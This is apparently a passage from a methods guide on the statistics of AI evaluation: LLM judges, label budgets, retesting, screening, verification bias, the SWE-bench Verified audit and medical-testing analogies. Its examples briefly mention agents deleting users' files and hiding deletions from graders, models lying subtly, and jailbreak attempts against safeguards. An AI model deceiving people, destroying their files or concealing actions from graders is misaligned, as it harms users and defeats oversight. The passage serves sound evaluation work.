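Human labels are often the most expensive part of a test. In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, adding its verdicts can at best halve the number of human labels needed for a given precision. This limit applies to any unbiased method of combining verdicts with labels, even when the number of verdicts is unlimited.

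The correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and the human labels limits how much the judge can help. The verdicts can predict a share ρ² of the variation in the labels. More verdicts reduce the error from that share, but only more labels can reduce the error from the rest. So an estimate from n labels and the judge's verdicts is at best as precise as one from n/(1 − ρ²) labels alone.

Dorner and colleagues show that ρ² can't exceed 0.5 if the judge agrees with the human labels at least half the time but no more often than the model is right. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and the judge is wrong about 100 of the answers. In the most favourable case, the judge rejects all 100 wrong answers and also 100 right ones. ρ² is then 0.44, and 100 labels are as useful as 180 would be without the judge. If the judge instead accepts 50 wrong answers and rejects 50 right ones, ρ² is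 0.20, and 100 labels are as useful as about 125.

An evaluator who knows the judge's J can calculate ρ² directly:

ρ² = J² × true rate × (1 − true rate) / [apparent rate × (1 − apparent rate)].

For the earlier deception grader, with a J of 0.88 and a base rate of 0.5%, this gives 0.16, so 100 randomly chosen labels are worth only about 119. The grader is right 98% of the time, but the model is honest 99.5% of the time, so the limit applies. Even an accurate grader can save very few labels when the behaviour is rare.

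Dorner and colleagues also measured the possible savings on two older benchmarks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the factor stayed below two except when strong models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, a set of conversations, the factor never reached two with GPT-4 as the judge, even for weak models. Using the judge's confidence instead of a yes or no raised the factor somewhat, but it remained below two for the strongest models.

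The limit doesn't apply when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, since a judge can then make fewer mistakes than the model. With a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model, each human label could be worth up to four labels used without a judge. The *VisualNeedle* grader, which compares responses with a reference answer, has a ρ² of about 0.87, so each label could be worth more than seven. The proof also assumes that people label a random sample, and choosing which outputs to label can sometimes work better.

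### How many labels to buy

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, turns the same idea into a plan for a test. The judge scores all N outputs, and people label a random n of them. With R² as the estimate of ρ² and σ² as the variance of the human labels, Kim's formula can be rearranged to

variance = σ² × [R²/N + (1 − R²)/n].

To match the precision of n* human labels without a judge, the evaluator needs

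n = n* × (1 − R²) / (1 − R² × n*/N).

Kim's example has a target of 200 labels, 2,000 judge scores and an R² of 0.7. The formula gives 200 × 0.3 / 0.93, or 65 labels. With only 400 judge scores it gives 93 labels, and with unlimited scores it gives 60.

| R² | Labels needed with 2,000 judge scores | Minimum with unlimited scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 164 | 160 |
| 0.5 | 106 | 100 |
| 0.7 | 65 | 60 |
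| 0.9 | 22 | 20 |

An R² of 0.7 is optimistic for a judge grading a model at least as capable as itself, since Dorner and colleagues found a limit of 0.5 for such judges. When the model's accuracy is 50%, reaching an R² of 0.7 requires a judge with a sensitivity and specificity of about 92% each. At the same accuracy, the highest J that Fiedler measured, 0.67, would give an R² of only about 0.45 to 0.50.

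Saha and colleagues put the price of a human judgment at $5 and a judge's at a cent or less. At a cent per judge score, 65 human labels and 2,000 judge scores cost $345, while 200 human labels alone cost $1,000. But every judge score also needs a model output, so the plan with the judge requires 1,800 more outputs. It becomes the more expensive plan if each output costs more than about 36 cents.

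Kim warns that a small pilot may overestimate R². If the evaluator buys 65 labels expecting an R² of 0.7 and it is really 0.5, the result is only as precise as one from 126 labels, not the expected 200. With a pilot of 30 labels, an estimate of 0.7 has a 95% interval of very roughly 0.47 to 0.85, so the evaluator could need anywhere from 33 labels (at 0.85) to 111 (at 0.47). Planning with an R² near the bottom of that interval is safer.

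People should label more of the kinds of output that the judge predicts badly. This is Neyman allocation again, with the judge's prediction error in place of the variation between runs. In one of Kim's examples, there are two kinds of output, 500 of each, with R² values of 0.8 and 0.3. The best plan is to label 33 of the first kind and 61 of the second, or 94 in total. Labelling both kinds at the same rate would take about 101. Kim's largest saving was 12.9%, so a simple random sample is usually good enough.

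### An order for spending

The budget should go first to checking the grader, because adding tasks or runs won't correct a grader that adds 4 points to every score. If people label a random sample of the outputs under test, the same labels can be used to measure the grader's errors, estimate R² and help correct the score, so they also count towards the labelling needed for the test itself. The split between right and wrong answers in a separate calibration set matters less.

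After that, the evaluator can calculate each term of the variance and spend on reducing the largest. Suppose there are 1,000 outputs and 100 labels, the model's accuracy is near 50%, and R² is 0.4. The term for the outputs is 0.25 × 0.4 / 1,000 = 0.0001, and the term for the labels is 0.25 × 0.6 / 100 = 0.0015. The standard error is 4.0 percentage points. Doubling the outputs would lower it to 3.9, while doubling the labels would lower it to 2.9.

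If the prices differ, dividing each term by the money already spent on that input gives the amount by which the next dollar would reduce the variance. With outputs at $1 and labels at $5, the evaluator has spent $1,000 on outputs and $500 on labels, and the next dollar would reduce the variance 30 times as much if spent on labels as on outputs. Labels remain the better purchase until the evaluator has about 550 of them, at which point the standard error is 1.9 points.

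Once spending on more outputs is more useful than spending on more human labels, the evaluator has to choose between new tasks and repeated runs. New tasks come first if the score should describe a wider field than the benchmark itself. If it should describe only a fixed benchmark, the evaluator should run every task once and then repeat them all equally often. Shen and colleagues' results suggest that repeating some tasks more than others starts to help at around eight runs per task, and even then it narrows the interval by only about 7%.

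## Choosing which models, behaviours and results to test again

Developers usually test several models, or several versions of one, for dozens of behaviours. After the first round, they may have some money left for retests. Spreading it evenly over all the results would add little to each, so they have to choose which ones to test again.

### Where a second test could change the decision

A retest is worth paying for if the first result could plausibly be wrong and the mistake would change what the developer does. It is worth more when the wrong decision would cost more. Suppose a developer wants to fix any behaviour that occurs in more than 3% of runs, and has tested two models for flattery and for deleting users' files, with 100 runs each. For flattery, ignoring a real problem would cost $10,000, and so would an unnecessary fix. For file deletion, ignoring a real problem would cost $1 million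 and an unnecessary fix would cost $100,000.

| Model and behaviour | Hits in 100 runs | Decision so far | Chance it is wrong | Cost if wrong | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, flattery | 2 | Leave alone | 41% | $10,000 | $4,100 |
| A, deleting files | 0 | Leave alone | 5% | $1,000,000 | $46,000 |
| B, flattery | 20 | Fix | Near 0% | $10,000 | Near $0 |
| B, deleting files | 5 | Fix | 8% | $100,000 | $8,400 |

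Even a perfect retest can't save more than the expected loss, so if a retest costs $5,000, only the two results for deleting files could justify one. The cleanest result in the table is the most valuable one to retest. The result closest to its limit, with 2 hits against a limit of 3%, isn't worth retesting.

The chances in the table assume that every true rate was equally likely before the test, which is pessimistic for rare behaviours, and that the grader is perfect. If the grader catches only half of all deletions, the chance that model A exceeds the limit rises from 5% to 22%. Leaving it alone then has an expected loss of about $217,000, compared with an expected waste of about $78,000 from fixing it straight away, so fixing it is the better choice. More runs would help if the grader misses deletions at random, but if it misses every deletion of one kind, such as those the agent hides,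 the evaluator would need a different test.

### Alarms that come from luck

The worst results in the grid are the obvious ones to retest, but they are also the most likely to be exaggerated. *Search for computational modules in the C. elegans brain*, a study of a worm's nervous system, explains this with coins. A fair coin has about a 1% chance of landing heads 62 or more times in 100 tosses, so if 100 fair coins are tossed 100 times each, about one should look biased.

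Suppose an evaluator tests ten models for 20 behaviours and runs each of the 200 model-behaviour pairs 100 times. Every pair has a true rate of 2%, and 5 or more hits trigger an alarm. The chance of that is 5.1% for each pair, so about 10 pairs will trigger an alarm by luck. The average observed rate among those pairs will be 5.4%, nearly three times the true rate. The worst pair will more likely than not show 7% or more.

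If the evaluator then runs each of the 10 pairs another 1,000 times, the new results will centre on 2% and mostly fall between 1.1% and 2.9%. A pair with a true rate of 5% would mostly score between 3.6% and 6.4%, so the retest can distinguish a true rate of 5% from one of 2%. The retest takes 10,000 runs, half as many as the first round.

The final estimate should use only the new runs. The evaluator chose these pairs because their first results were high, which was partly luck, so including those results would make the estimate too high. Pooling the first 100 runs with 1,000 new ones would give an average of 2.3%, which is only slightly too high. With only 100 new runs, the pooled average would be 3.7%.

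Luck also makes some results look too good. In the same grid, about 27 pairs would have no hits. A developer who releases the version with the fewest hits and publishes that count as its safety record is likely to understate that version's true hit rate.

Retesting removes only the luck that changes between runs. If the evaluator reuses the same prompts and those prompts are unusually provocative, the retest will repeat the high result. New prompts are better if the conclusion is about behaviour in general. A retest with the same grader will also repeat the grader's bias. If the models never misbehave and the grader has a false positive rate of 2%, the first results for all 200 pairs and the retests will look exactly as they do in this example.

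### Correcting for selection without new runs

When new runs aren't possible, for example because the developer has withdrawn the model, the evaluator can require stronger evidence for each pair. To keep the chance of any false alarm across 200 pairs below 5%, the evaluator has to keep each pair's chance below 0.025%. This raises the alarm threshold from 5 hits to 9, which makes the test much less sensitive.

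| True rate of the pair | Chance of an alarm at 5 hits | Chance of an alarm at 9 hits |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 0.02% |
| 5% | 56% | 6% |
| 10% | 98% | 68% |

For most safety tests, it is therefore better to keep the low threshold for the first round, then use new runs to rule out results that were flagged by chance.

The evaluator can also correct the estimates themselves by comparing the spread of results with the spread that chance alone would produce. With a rate of 2% and 100 runs, chance gives a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points, or a variance of about 2. If the observed rates have a standard deviation of 2 points, their variance is 4, so about half of it reflects real differences between the pairs. The corrected rate is

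corrected rate = grid average + real share of the variance × (observed rate − grid average).

With a real share of 0.5, a pair observed at 6% in a grid that averages 2% would get a corrected rate of 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 4%. In the example where every pair's true rate is 2%, the real share would be close to zero, and the correction would move every pair's rate to about 2%.

This correction works well on average, but it relies on the true rates varying smoothly around the grid average. If 199 pairs are ordinary and one is truly dangerous, the correction will lower the estimated rate for the dangerous one too, so it is a poor reason to dismiss an alarm about a severe behaviour.

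### Looking at the results more than once

An evaluator who checks the results during a test, and stops as soon as they look alarming, has many chances to raise a false alarm. If the evaluator runs a significance test at the 5% level after each of five equal batches, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%. Using the 1% level each time keeps that chance below 5%.

Another rule lets the evaluator check the results after every run. The evaluator chooses an acceptable rate, such as 2%, and a worrying rate, such as 5%, then tracks the probability of the results so far at 5% divided by their probability at 2%. This ratio starts at 1. Each hit multiplies it by 0.05/0.02 = 2.5, and each clean run by 0.95/0.98 ≈ 0.97. The evaluator raises an alarm if the ratio reaches 20 and clears the model if it falls to 1/20.

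If the true rate is 2% or lower, the ratio has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however often the evaluator checks it. Five hits in 100 runs give a ratio of about 5, so testing continues, while seven give about 34. On average, this rule needs roughly 200 runs to reach a decision if the true rate is 2% or 5%, and more if the rate is in between.

The 1 in 20 limit applies to each pair separately. When retesting 10 pairs, the evaluator can reset each ratio to 1 and raise the alarm threshold to 200, which keeps the chance of any false alarm among them below 5%.

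A rule like this gives a sound decision but a poor estimate of the rate. An alarm always comes just after a hit, often after several close together, so the observed rate at that moment tends to be too high. If evaluators want to publish a rate, they should estimate it from a separate batch with a fixed number of runs.

Testers also have to write down the rule for when to stop before they start, because stopping at a convenient moment can hide a real problem as easily as it can create a false one. Suppose a model passes if it has fewer than 5 hits in 100 runs. A model with a true hit rate of 5% has a 44% chance of passing. If the developer can run the test up to three times and stop at the first pass, the chance of getting a pass to publish rises to 82%.

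### Requiring any positive or all positives

When an evaluator has several verdicts on the same case, the result depends on how they combine. Under an "any" rule, one positive verdict is enough. Under an "all" rule, every verdict has to be positive. If the verdicts err independently, then for k verdicts

- "any" has a sensitivity of 1 − (1 − sensitivity)ᵏ and a false positive rate of 1 − (1 − false positive rate)ᵏ;
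- "all" has a sensitivity of sensitivityᵏ and a false positive rate of (false positive rate)ᵏ.

The table applies these rules to the earlier deception grader at a base rate of 0.5%. The grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 2%.

| Rule | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict | 90% | 2% | 18% |
| Any of three | 99.9% | 5.9% | 8% |
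| Two of three | 97.2% | 0.12% | 80% |
| All three | 72.9% | 0.0008% | 99.8% |

Taking the majority of three verdicts improves both error rates, but by less if all three come from the same judge, because repeated runs tend to share mistakes.

Evaluators often use an "any" rule without calling it that. When testing whether attackers can get past a model's safeguards, they may make 50 attempts at each harmful request and count the request as a success if any attempt works. With a false positive rate of 2% per attempt, a request that the model refused all 50 times still has a 64% chance of counting as a success. Evaluators could reduce this to about 5% by lowering the false positive rate to 0.1%, or they could have a person read the response that was marked as a success.

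Making 50 attempts is useful because an attacker who can try 50 times needs only one success. An "all" rule would instead measure whether the attack works every time. The evaluator should choose the rule that matches the risk, then make sure the grader is accurate enough for that rule.

### Screening, then confirmation

One form of the "all" rule is to run a cheap screen first, then a more expensive confirmation test only on the cases that the screen flags. Suppose 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain some misbehaviour, a base rate of 1%. The screen has 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and the confirmation test has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity.

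| | Real cases | False alarms | Total | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 100 | – | 10,000 | 1% |
| After the screen | 95 | 495 | 590 | 16% |
| After confirmation | 85.5 | 5 | 90.5 | 95% |

At a cent per transcript for the screen and $5 for the confirmation test, this costs about $3,050. Using the confirmation test on every transcript would cost $50,000. It would find 90 real cases instead of 85 or 86, but it would also wrongly flag 99 of the 9,900 clean transcripts (1%), so its predictive value would be only 48%.

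The predictive value of 95% depends on the two tests making different mistakes. Both may misread a transcript in which an agent jokes about lying or writes a dishonest character in a story. If the confirmation test wrongly confirms half of the screen's 495 false alarms, about 248 remain and the predictive value falls to 26%. The confirmation test's specificity on randomly chosen clean transcripts could still be as high as 97.5%, because the screen wrongly flags only 5% of them.

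An evaluator should therefore measure the confirmation test's specificity on the screen's false alarms, because those are the cases the test will have to reject. Using different evidence in the second test also helps. If a judge has flagged an agent's statement as a lie, another judge reading the same conversation could misread it in the same way. Checking the statement against a log of what the agent did is more likely to expose the mistake.

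The confirmation test can't recover real cases that the screen missed. In this example, the screen misses 5 real cases and the confirmation test wrongly rejects 9 or 10 more. If the screen's sensitivity were 50%, about 90% of the confirmed cases would still be real, and no one could tell from the reviewed cases that the screen had missed half of the misbehaviour.

### The bias from checking only the flagged cases

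Reviewers who read only the 590 flagged transcripts would learn the screen's predictive value, but they couldn't calculate its sensitivity. They would find 95 real cases and none that the screen had missed, so its apparent sensitivity would be 100%. Its apparent specificity would be 0%, because every clean transcript they read would be a false alarm.

Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, call this *partial verification bias*. In medicine, it often arises because the definitive test is an operation or a biopsy, which doctors don't want to perform on people who seem healthy. Checking everyone doesn't remove the problem if positives get a better reference test than negatives. Pavlou and colleagues warn that this makes both sensitivity and specificity look too high. An AI developer could easily do the same by having researchers study each flagged transcript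 and using a cheap model to skim the rest.

Hawkins and colleagues warned against *discrepant analysis*, which means re-checking only the results on which two tests disagree. There is a sensible reason for wanting to do this. As Green, Black and Johnson (1998) explain in *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates*, a new test that is more sensitive than the old one will find infections that the old one missed. A simple comparison would count those findings as mistakes. It would also count it as a mistake when an AI judge noticed an error that human labellers had overlooked.

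But the re-check can only make the new test look more accurate. McAdam (2000), in *Discrepant Analysis*, gave an example with 40 disputed results. The new test's apparent sensitivity and specificity rose whether the results were re-checked with a real laboratory test or by tossing a coin.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Before the re-check | 91.2% | 95.2% |
| After a re-check with a laboratory test | 92.8% | 99.7% |
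| After a re-check with a coin | 92.1% | 97.5% |

An apparent mistake becomes a correct result whenever the coin matches the new test, and the count stays the same when it matches the old one. In *Discrepant Analysis Is an Inappropriate and Unscientific Method*, Hadgu (2000) endorsed McAdam's conclusion.

Re-checking only the cases where two tests disagree misses the cases where both are wrong, even if the re-check is perfect. *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), from the FDA, the American regulator of drugs and medical devices, gives an example with 220 patients. The new and old tests disagree on 9 of them, and a perfect reference test supports the new test in 8 of those cases. Counting those 8 as agreements raises the apparent agreement from 95.9% to 99.5%. But both tests were wrong on another 7 patients, who were not re-checked because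 the tests agreed on them.

| New test | Compared with the old test | After re-checking the 9 disagreements | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90.9% | 97.8% | 86.3% |
| Specificity | 97.2% | 100% | 99.4% |

In this example, the re-check moves the estimate of specificity closer to the true value but the estimate of sensitivity further from it. Some researchers had defended discrepant analysis by arguing that its estimates of specificity have little bias, which Hadgu (2001) disputes in *Discrepant analysis*. Bias in sensitivity is the bigger concern for an evaluator of rare behaviours. *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* (1998) found that the bias is usually upward, and that a low proportion of true positives particularly affects the size of the bias in sensitivity and predictive value.

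Re-checking disagreements has one legitimate use. According to the FDA guidance, a perfect re-check can show which of two tests is right more often, though not by how much. A developer deciding whether to replace an old judge could have experts settle the cases on which the old and new judges differ. Running either judge again on those cases could not replace the experts because, according to the FDA, repeating a test does not show how accurate it is.

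### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

Selection also affects audits of benchmarks. Software engineers screened the 500 programming problems in SWE-bench Verified for faults in 2024. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of them, chosen because its o3 model hadn't solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported.

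The audit found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required specific implementation details. For example, one set of tests imports a function called "get_annotation", a name that never appears in the instructions, so a working solution that uses a different name fails. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the instructions didn't mention. One task describes a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a change that fixed three bugs. The other 7 had miscellaneous faults.

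The 59.4% rate comes from problems that a strong model often failed. Faulty tests are one reason a model fails, so this rate should not be applied to the other 362 problems. If all of those were sound, the rate for the whole benchmark would be 82 out of 500, or 16.4%. OpenAI's later estimate that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro is broken also uses the whole benchmark as the denominator, so it should be compared with the 16.4%. Both estimates are probably too low, because neither audit covered the problems that its first filter had not selected.

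Rechecking the problems a model failed is an efficient way to find tests that reject correct solutions, but a poor way to find tests that accept wrong ones, because the model appears to have solved those problems. The maintainers in METR's study reviewed patches that had passed the tests and judged roughly half of them unfit to merge.

Unexpected successes can also deserve a second look because the model may have seen relevant information in training. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one problem require a parameter called "edit_only", which the instructions don't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included a statement that the parameter had appeared in a particular release of the software, so the model was using information from its training.

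OpenAI then searched for this kind of prior knowledge across the whole benchmark. GPT-5 questioned three models about each problem for up to 15 turns, and a judge rated how much each model revealed. A second judge checked whether GPT-5 had given the answer away in the cases rated "strong", and people reviewed the published examples. This screening followed by confirmation provides good evidence for OpenAI's claim that all the models had seen some of the problems. It couldn't establish how many they had seen, because a model might know a solution that it didn't reveal under questioning.

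A random sample of the 362 remaining problems could have been used to estimate how many problems in the whole benchmark are faulty. Suppose engineers reviewed 60 of them and found 6 to be faulty. Each of the 60 represents about six problems, so about 36 of the 362 would be faulty. Adding the 82 already known to be faulty gives an estimate of 118 out of 500, or 24%, with a margin of about 5 percentage points.

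### Checking a known share of everything

The same remedy works for any screen. The evaluator checks all the flagged cases, or a random sample of them, and also a random sample of the unflagged ones. The evaluator then weights each reviewed case by the inverse of its chance of selection, so if reviewers read 1 in 20 cases from a group, each one they read counts as 20.

In the screening example, the evaluator could divide the 10,000 transcripts into three groups by the screen's score. Suppose four of the five cases the screen missed have scores just below the threshold and the fifth has a low score.

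| Group | Transcripts | Share reviewed | Real cases found | Weight | Estimated real cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 590 | All | 95 | 1 | 95 |
| Just below the threshold | 1,010 | 1 in 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| All others | 8,400 | 1 in 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,515 transcripts | 97 | | 99 |

The estimate is 99 real cases, close to the true 100. Without the weights, dividing 97 by 1,515 would give a rate of 6.4% instead of 1%. The weighted counts also give the screen a sensitivity of 95 out of 99, or 96%.

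That sensitivity is much less certain than it looks. The fifth missed case had a 1 in 20 chance of being in the sample, where it would have counted as 20 and lowered the estimated sensitivity to 80%. By the rule of three, finding nothing in 420 transcripts is compatible with about 60 real cases among the 8,400. An evaluator who needs to know what the screen misses has to read many more transcripts that look harmless.

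Pinterest uses weighted sampling of this kind to estimate what share of views on its platform go to content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which has run daily for more than a year. Existing safety models give each item a risk score, and the chance of sampling an item is roughly proportional to its views multiplied by that score. If two items are equally popular but one has ten times the risk score, that item is about ten times as likely to be sampled and counts about a tenth as much in the estimate. A language model labels the sampled items, and people check a random subset of its labels.

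In three policy areas, the risk scores raised the share of violations in the sample by factors of 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4, compared with sampling by views alone. The number of labels needed can fall by less than those factors. Some real violations may have low risk scores, and the few that enter the sample get very large weights. Dobi and colleagues note that a handful of such items can move the day's estimate, so they publish an "effective sample size", which falls as the weights become more unequal.

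Inaccurate risk scores make the estimate less precise but don't bias it, because the calculation corrects for each item's known chance of selection. The formula includes a small constant so that even items with scores near zero have some chance of selection. The estimate would miss any violations among items that had no chance of being selected. When Pinterest replaces the model that produces the scores, it runs the old and new versions side by side and checks that their estimates agree within statistical uncertainty.

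None of this corrects wrong labels. If the language model marks 1% of harmless items as violations, the weighted estimate will include those errors. Dobi and colleagues give the Rogan–Gladen formula as an optional correction, but they prefer to monitor the labeller's error rates and leave the main figure uncorrected. They report that in many policy areas, labelling quality and changes in the mix of topics cause more of the day-to-day variation than sampling does, and that a larger sample doesn't help when labelling quality is the limiting factor.

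An evaluator could use an activation probe to supply the risk scores. Even if the probe raises too many false alarms to be used alone, it could still help human reviewers find the transcripts most likely to contain a rare behaviour. The probe's mistakes would widen the interval around the estimated rate but would not bias the estimate, provided that every transcript had some chance of review and the evaluator recorded that chance.

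## What carries over from medical testing and what does not

Medical researchers also review a known share of each group and weight the results, which they call a two-phase design. The method works for AI models too because it depends only on how the evaluator chose the cases. The equation for the apparent rate also carries over, because that rate is the sum of true and false positives whether the cases are transcripts or blood samples. The sensitivity and specificity must still be right for the cases under test.

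Medical reporting rules are also useful. Under STARD, a guideline for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies, researchers should report missing and inconclusive results and explain how they handled them, but many don't. Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf (2023), in *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, cite a finding that only a third of the diagnostic studies in systematic reviews from 2005 to 2011 reported inconclusive results adequately.

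AI evaluations have the same problem when a run crashes or a judge gives no usable verdict. Suppose a judge flags 20 of 1,000 transcripts, passes 950, and fails on 30 because they are too long. Leaving out those 30 gives a rate of 2.1%, but if the judge had scored every transcript, it could have flagged anywhere from 2% to 5%. The agent may also have had the most opportunities to misbehave in the longest transcripts. Unclear verdicts need different treatment from failed ones. Stahlmann and colleagues warn that dropping borderline results can make a test look more accurate than it is, because only the clear cases remain.

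### The Santa Clara antibody survey

A small uncertainty in specificity can greatly change a result, as a well-known medical dispute shows. For *COVID-19 Antibody Seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California*, Bendavid, Mulaney and colleagues (2020) tested 3,330 people in April 2020 for coronavirus antibodies, which show past infection. Fifty people, or 1.5%, tested positive. After adjusting for the make-up of the sample and for errors in the test, they estimated that 2.5% to 4.2% of the county had been infected, which was 50 to 85 times the number of confirmed cases. This implied that the virus killed only 0.12% to 0.2% of the people it infected.

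The specificity data came from blood samples taken before the pandemic. The test was negative for 369 of 371 samples in the manufacturer's data and all 30 at Stanford, giving a combined specificity of 99.5% (399 of 401), with a 95% interval from 98.3% to 99.9%. The table applies the Rogan–Gladen formula to the raw 1.5%, before adjustment for the make-up of the sample.

| Specificity | False positives expected if nobody had been infected | Corrected infection rate |
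|---|---|---|
| 98.3% | 57 | −0.2% |
| 98.5% | 50 | 0% |
| 99.5% | 17 | 1.2% |
| 99.9% | 3 | 1.7% |

A specificity of 98.5% is within the interval, and at that specificity false positives could account for all 50 positive results. The sensitivity matters much less. The preprint gives a combined sensitivity of 80.3%, but its counts, 78 of 85 and 25 of 37, add up to 103 of 122, or 84.4%. Using one figure instead of the other changes the corrected rate by less than 0.1 percentage points.

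In *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, Gelman and Carpenter (2020) reanalysed the survey using 399 of 401 and 103 of 122. They considered every combination of infection rate, sensitivity and specificity, and gave more weight to those that fit the data better. The 95% interval for the infection rate ran from 0% to 1.8%, entirely below the headline range.

A revised preprint used 13 sets of specificity data and 3 sets of sensitivity data. The error rates differed between sets by more than chance would explain, so Gelman and Carpenter let them vary. This raised the upper end of the interval to 16%, because three sets give very little information about how much sensitivity varies between settings. When they assumed that it varied only moderately, the interval was 0.1% to 2.1%.

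An evaluator has a similar problem if they have calibrated a judge on three AI models and want to correct the score of a fourth. Even with thousands of labels for each model, they would have only three observations of how much the judge's error rates vary between models.

The survey team stood by its estimate in the journal version, *COVID-19 antibody seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California* (2021), which used 18 assessments of the test and reported 2.8%, with an interval of 1.3% to 4.2%. The estimate was 1.2% before the team weighted the sample to match the county's population, so more than half of the final figure comes from the weights. Weighting can't correct for people volunteering because they suspected they had been infected.

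Gelman and Carpenter say the data are consistent both with a true rate near zero and with the original claims. Individual results were just as hard to interpret. *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus* reports that the predictive values in this survey covered nearly the whole range from 0% to 100%.

A second test could have helped. *Anti-SARS-CoV-2 seroprevalence in King County, WA* describes a later survey that tested for antibodies against one protein of the virus, then for antibodies against a different protein to confirm the result. The survey estimated an infection rate of 3.9%, with an interval from 2.4% to 6.0%. Checking a judge's flags against a log of the agent's actions works the same way.

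### Sensitivity depends on the cases

A test's sensitivity and specificity can change with the patients, though people often treat them as fixed. In *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test*, Lunet, Peleteiro and colleagues (2009) studied *Helicobacter pylori*, a bacterium that infects the stomach. The same pathologists used a microscope to examine tissue from patients in Portugal and Mozambique, with a genetic test as the reference. They found the bacterium in 100 of 104 infected Portuguese patients (96.2%) but only 63 of 95 infected Mozambicans (66.3%).

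The likely reason is that infections in Mozambique were lighter and therefore easier to miss. Among patients who tested positive by both methods, 20.6% of the Mozambicans had a mild infection, compared with 5.0% of the Portuguese. Epidemiologists call this kind of difference a *spectrum effect*, and it can make a correction badly wrong. The pathologists found the bacterium in 63.7% of all the Mozambican patients. Correcting that figure with the Portuguese sensitivity would raise it to only about 66%, far below the 93.1% found by the genetic test.

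Specificity can change too. *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases* (Elie and Coste, 2008) compared cervical smear tests from routine screening with tests from clinics that saw women after an earlier abnormal result.

| | Routine screening | Referral clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Women tested | 1,320 | 461 |
| Base rate of abnormal tissue | 5% | 62% |
| Sensitivity, normal reading | 70% | 93% |
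| Specificity, normal reading | 94% | 60% |
| Sensitivity, blind reading | 75% | 89% |
| Specificity, blind reading | 92% | 77% |

For the blind reading, two pathologists examined each smear without knowing the woman's history and settled any disagreements. The gap between the settings narrowed, which suggests that the readers' expectations had caused some of it. A judge may also be more likely to label transcripts deceptive if its prompt says that they come from a deception test. Evaluators should therefore calibrate the judge with the same background information it will have in use.

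The cases a test has to detect can change much faster with AI models than they usually do in medicine, because a developer may replace a model within months. Suppose a judge catches 95% of blatant lies and 50% of subtle ones. If 80% of the lies in the calibration set are blatant, its measured sensitivity is 86%. If a new model lies as often as the old one but only 20% of its lies are blatant, the judge's sensitivity falls to 59%. Assuming no false positives, the measured rate of lying would fall by almost a third, and the new model would look more honest.

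An evaluator can correct for this by measuring sensitivity separately for each kind of lie, as Lee and colleagues suggest for short and long responses, but only if the calibration set contains both kinds. If the new model deceives people in a way no earlier model did, the old labels contain no information about whether the judge can detect it, so people have to label some of the new model's outputs.

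### Estimating error rates without labels

Sometimes nobody can supply trustworthy labels. Medical statisticians developed *latent class* methods for this problem. These methods treat each case's true status as unknown and estimate error rates from the pattern of agreement between several tests. Dawid and Skene published an influential version in 1979, and Hui and Walter showed in 1980 how to do this with two tests in two populations.

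Hui and Walter's method uses the results of two tests on two populations to estimate six unknowns, which are the sensitivity and specificity of each test and the base rate in each population. The tests sort each population into four groups: positive on both, positive on only the first, positive on only the second, and negative on both. The four shares add up to 100%, so three of them determine the fourth, and the two populations together supply six numbers. These are enough to solve for the six unknowns if the base rates differ, the error rates are the same in both populations, and the tests make their mistakes independently.

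With three judges, one set of transcripts is enough, because the eight possible combinations of verdicts supply seven numbers for seven unknowns. If the judges' mistakes are independent, two judges agree more often than chance only because both respond to the truth. The covariance of their verdicts, which is the share of cases that both flag minus the share expected by chance, is then

covariance = base rate × (1 − base rate) × J of the first judge × J of the second judge.

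Shared mistakes increase the covariance, so the judges look more accurate than they are. Suppose three judges each have a sensitivity and specificity of 80%, so J is 0.6, and the base rate is 50%. With independent mistakes, the covariance is 0.25 × 0.36 = 0.09. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, it rises to 0.17. An evaluator who assumed independence would then calculate a J of 0.82 and conclude that each judge has an error rate of 9%, when the true rate is 20%.

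In medicine, it can be reasonable to assume that two tests make independent errors when they detect different things. *Determination of the Diagnostic Performance of Laboratory Tests* used a latent class model to compare a genetic test for the coronavirus with a rapid test for its proteins, and found no evidence that their errors were related. Language models are more likely to share errors because their developers often use similar training data and methods.

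*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025) tested the independence assumption on repeated verdicts from the same judge. Seven open-weight models each judged 250 answers ten times under three prompts. On the balanced half of the benchmark, where about half the answers were correct, ten verdicts carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. A latent class model that assumed independence underestimated the judge's total error rate in all 42 settings. Its 95% intervals for the false acceptance rate never contained the value calculated from human labels.

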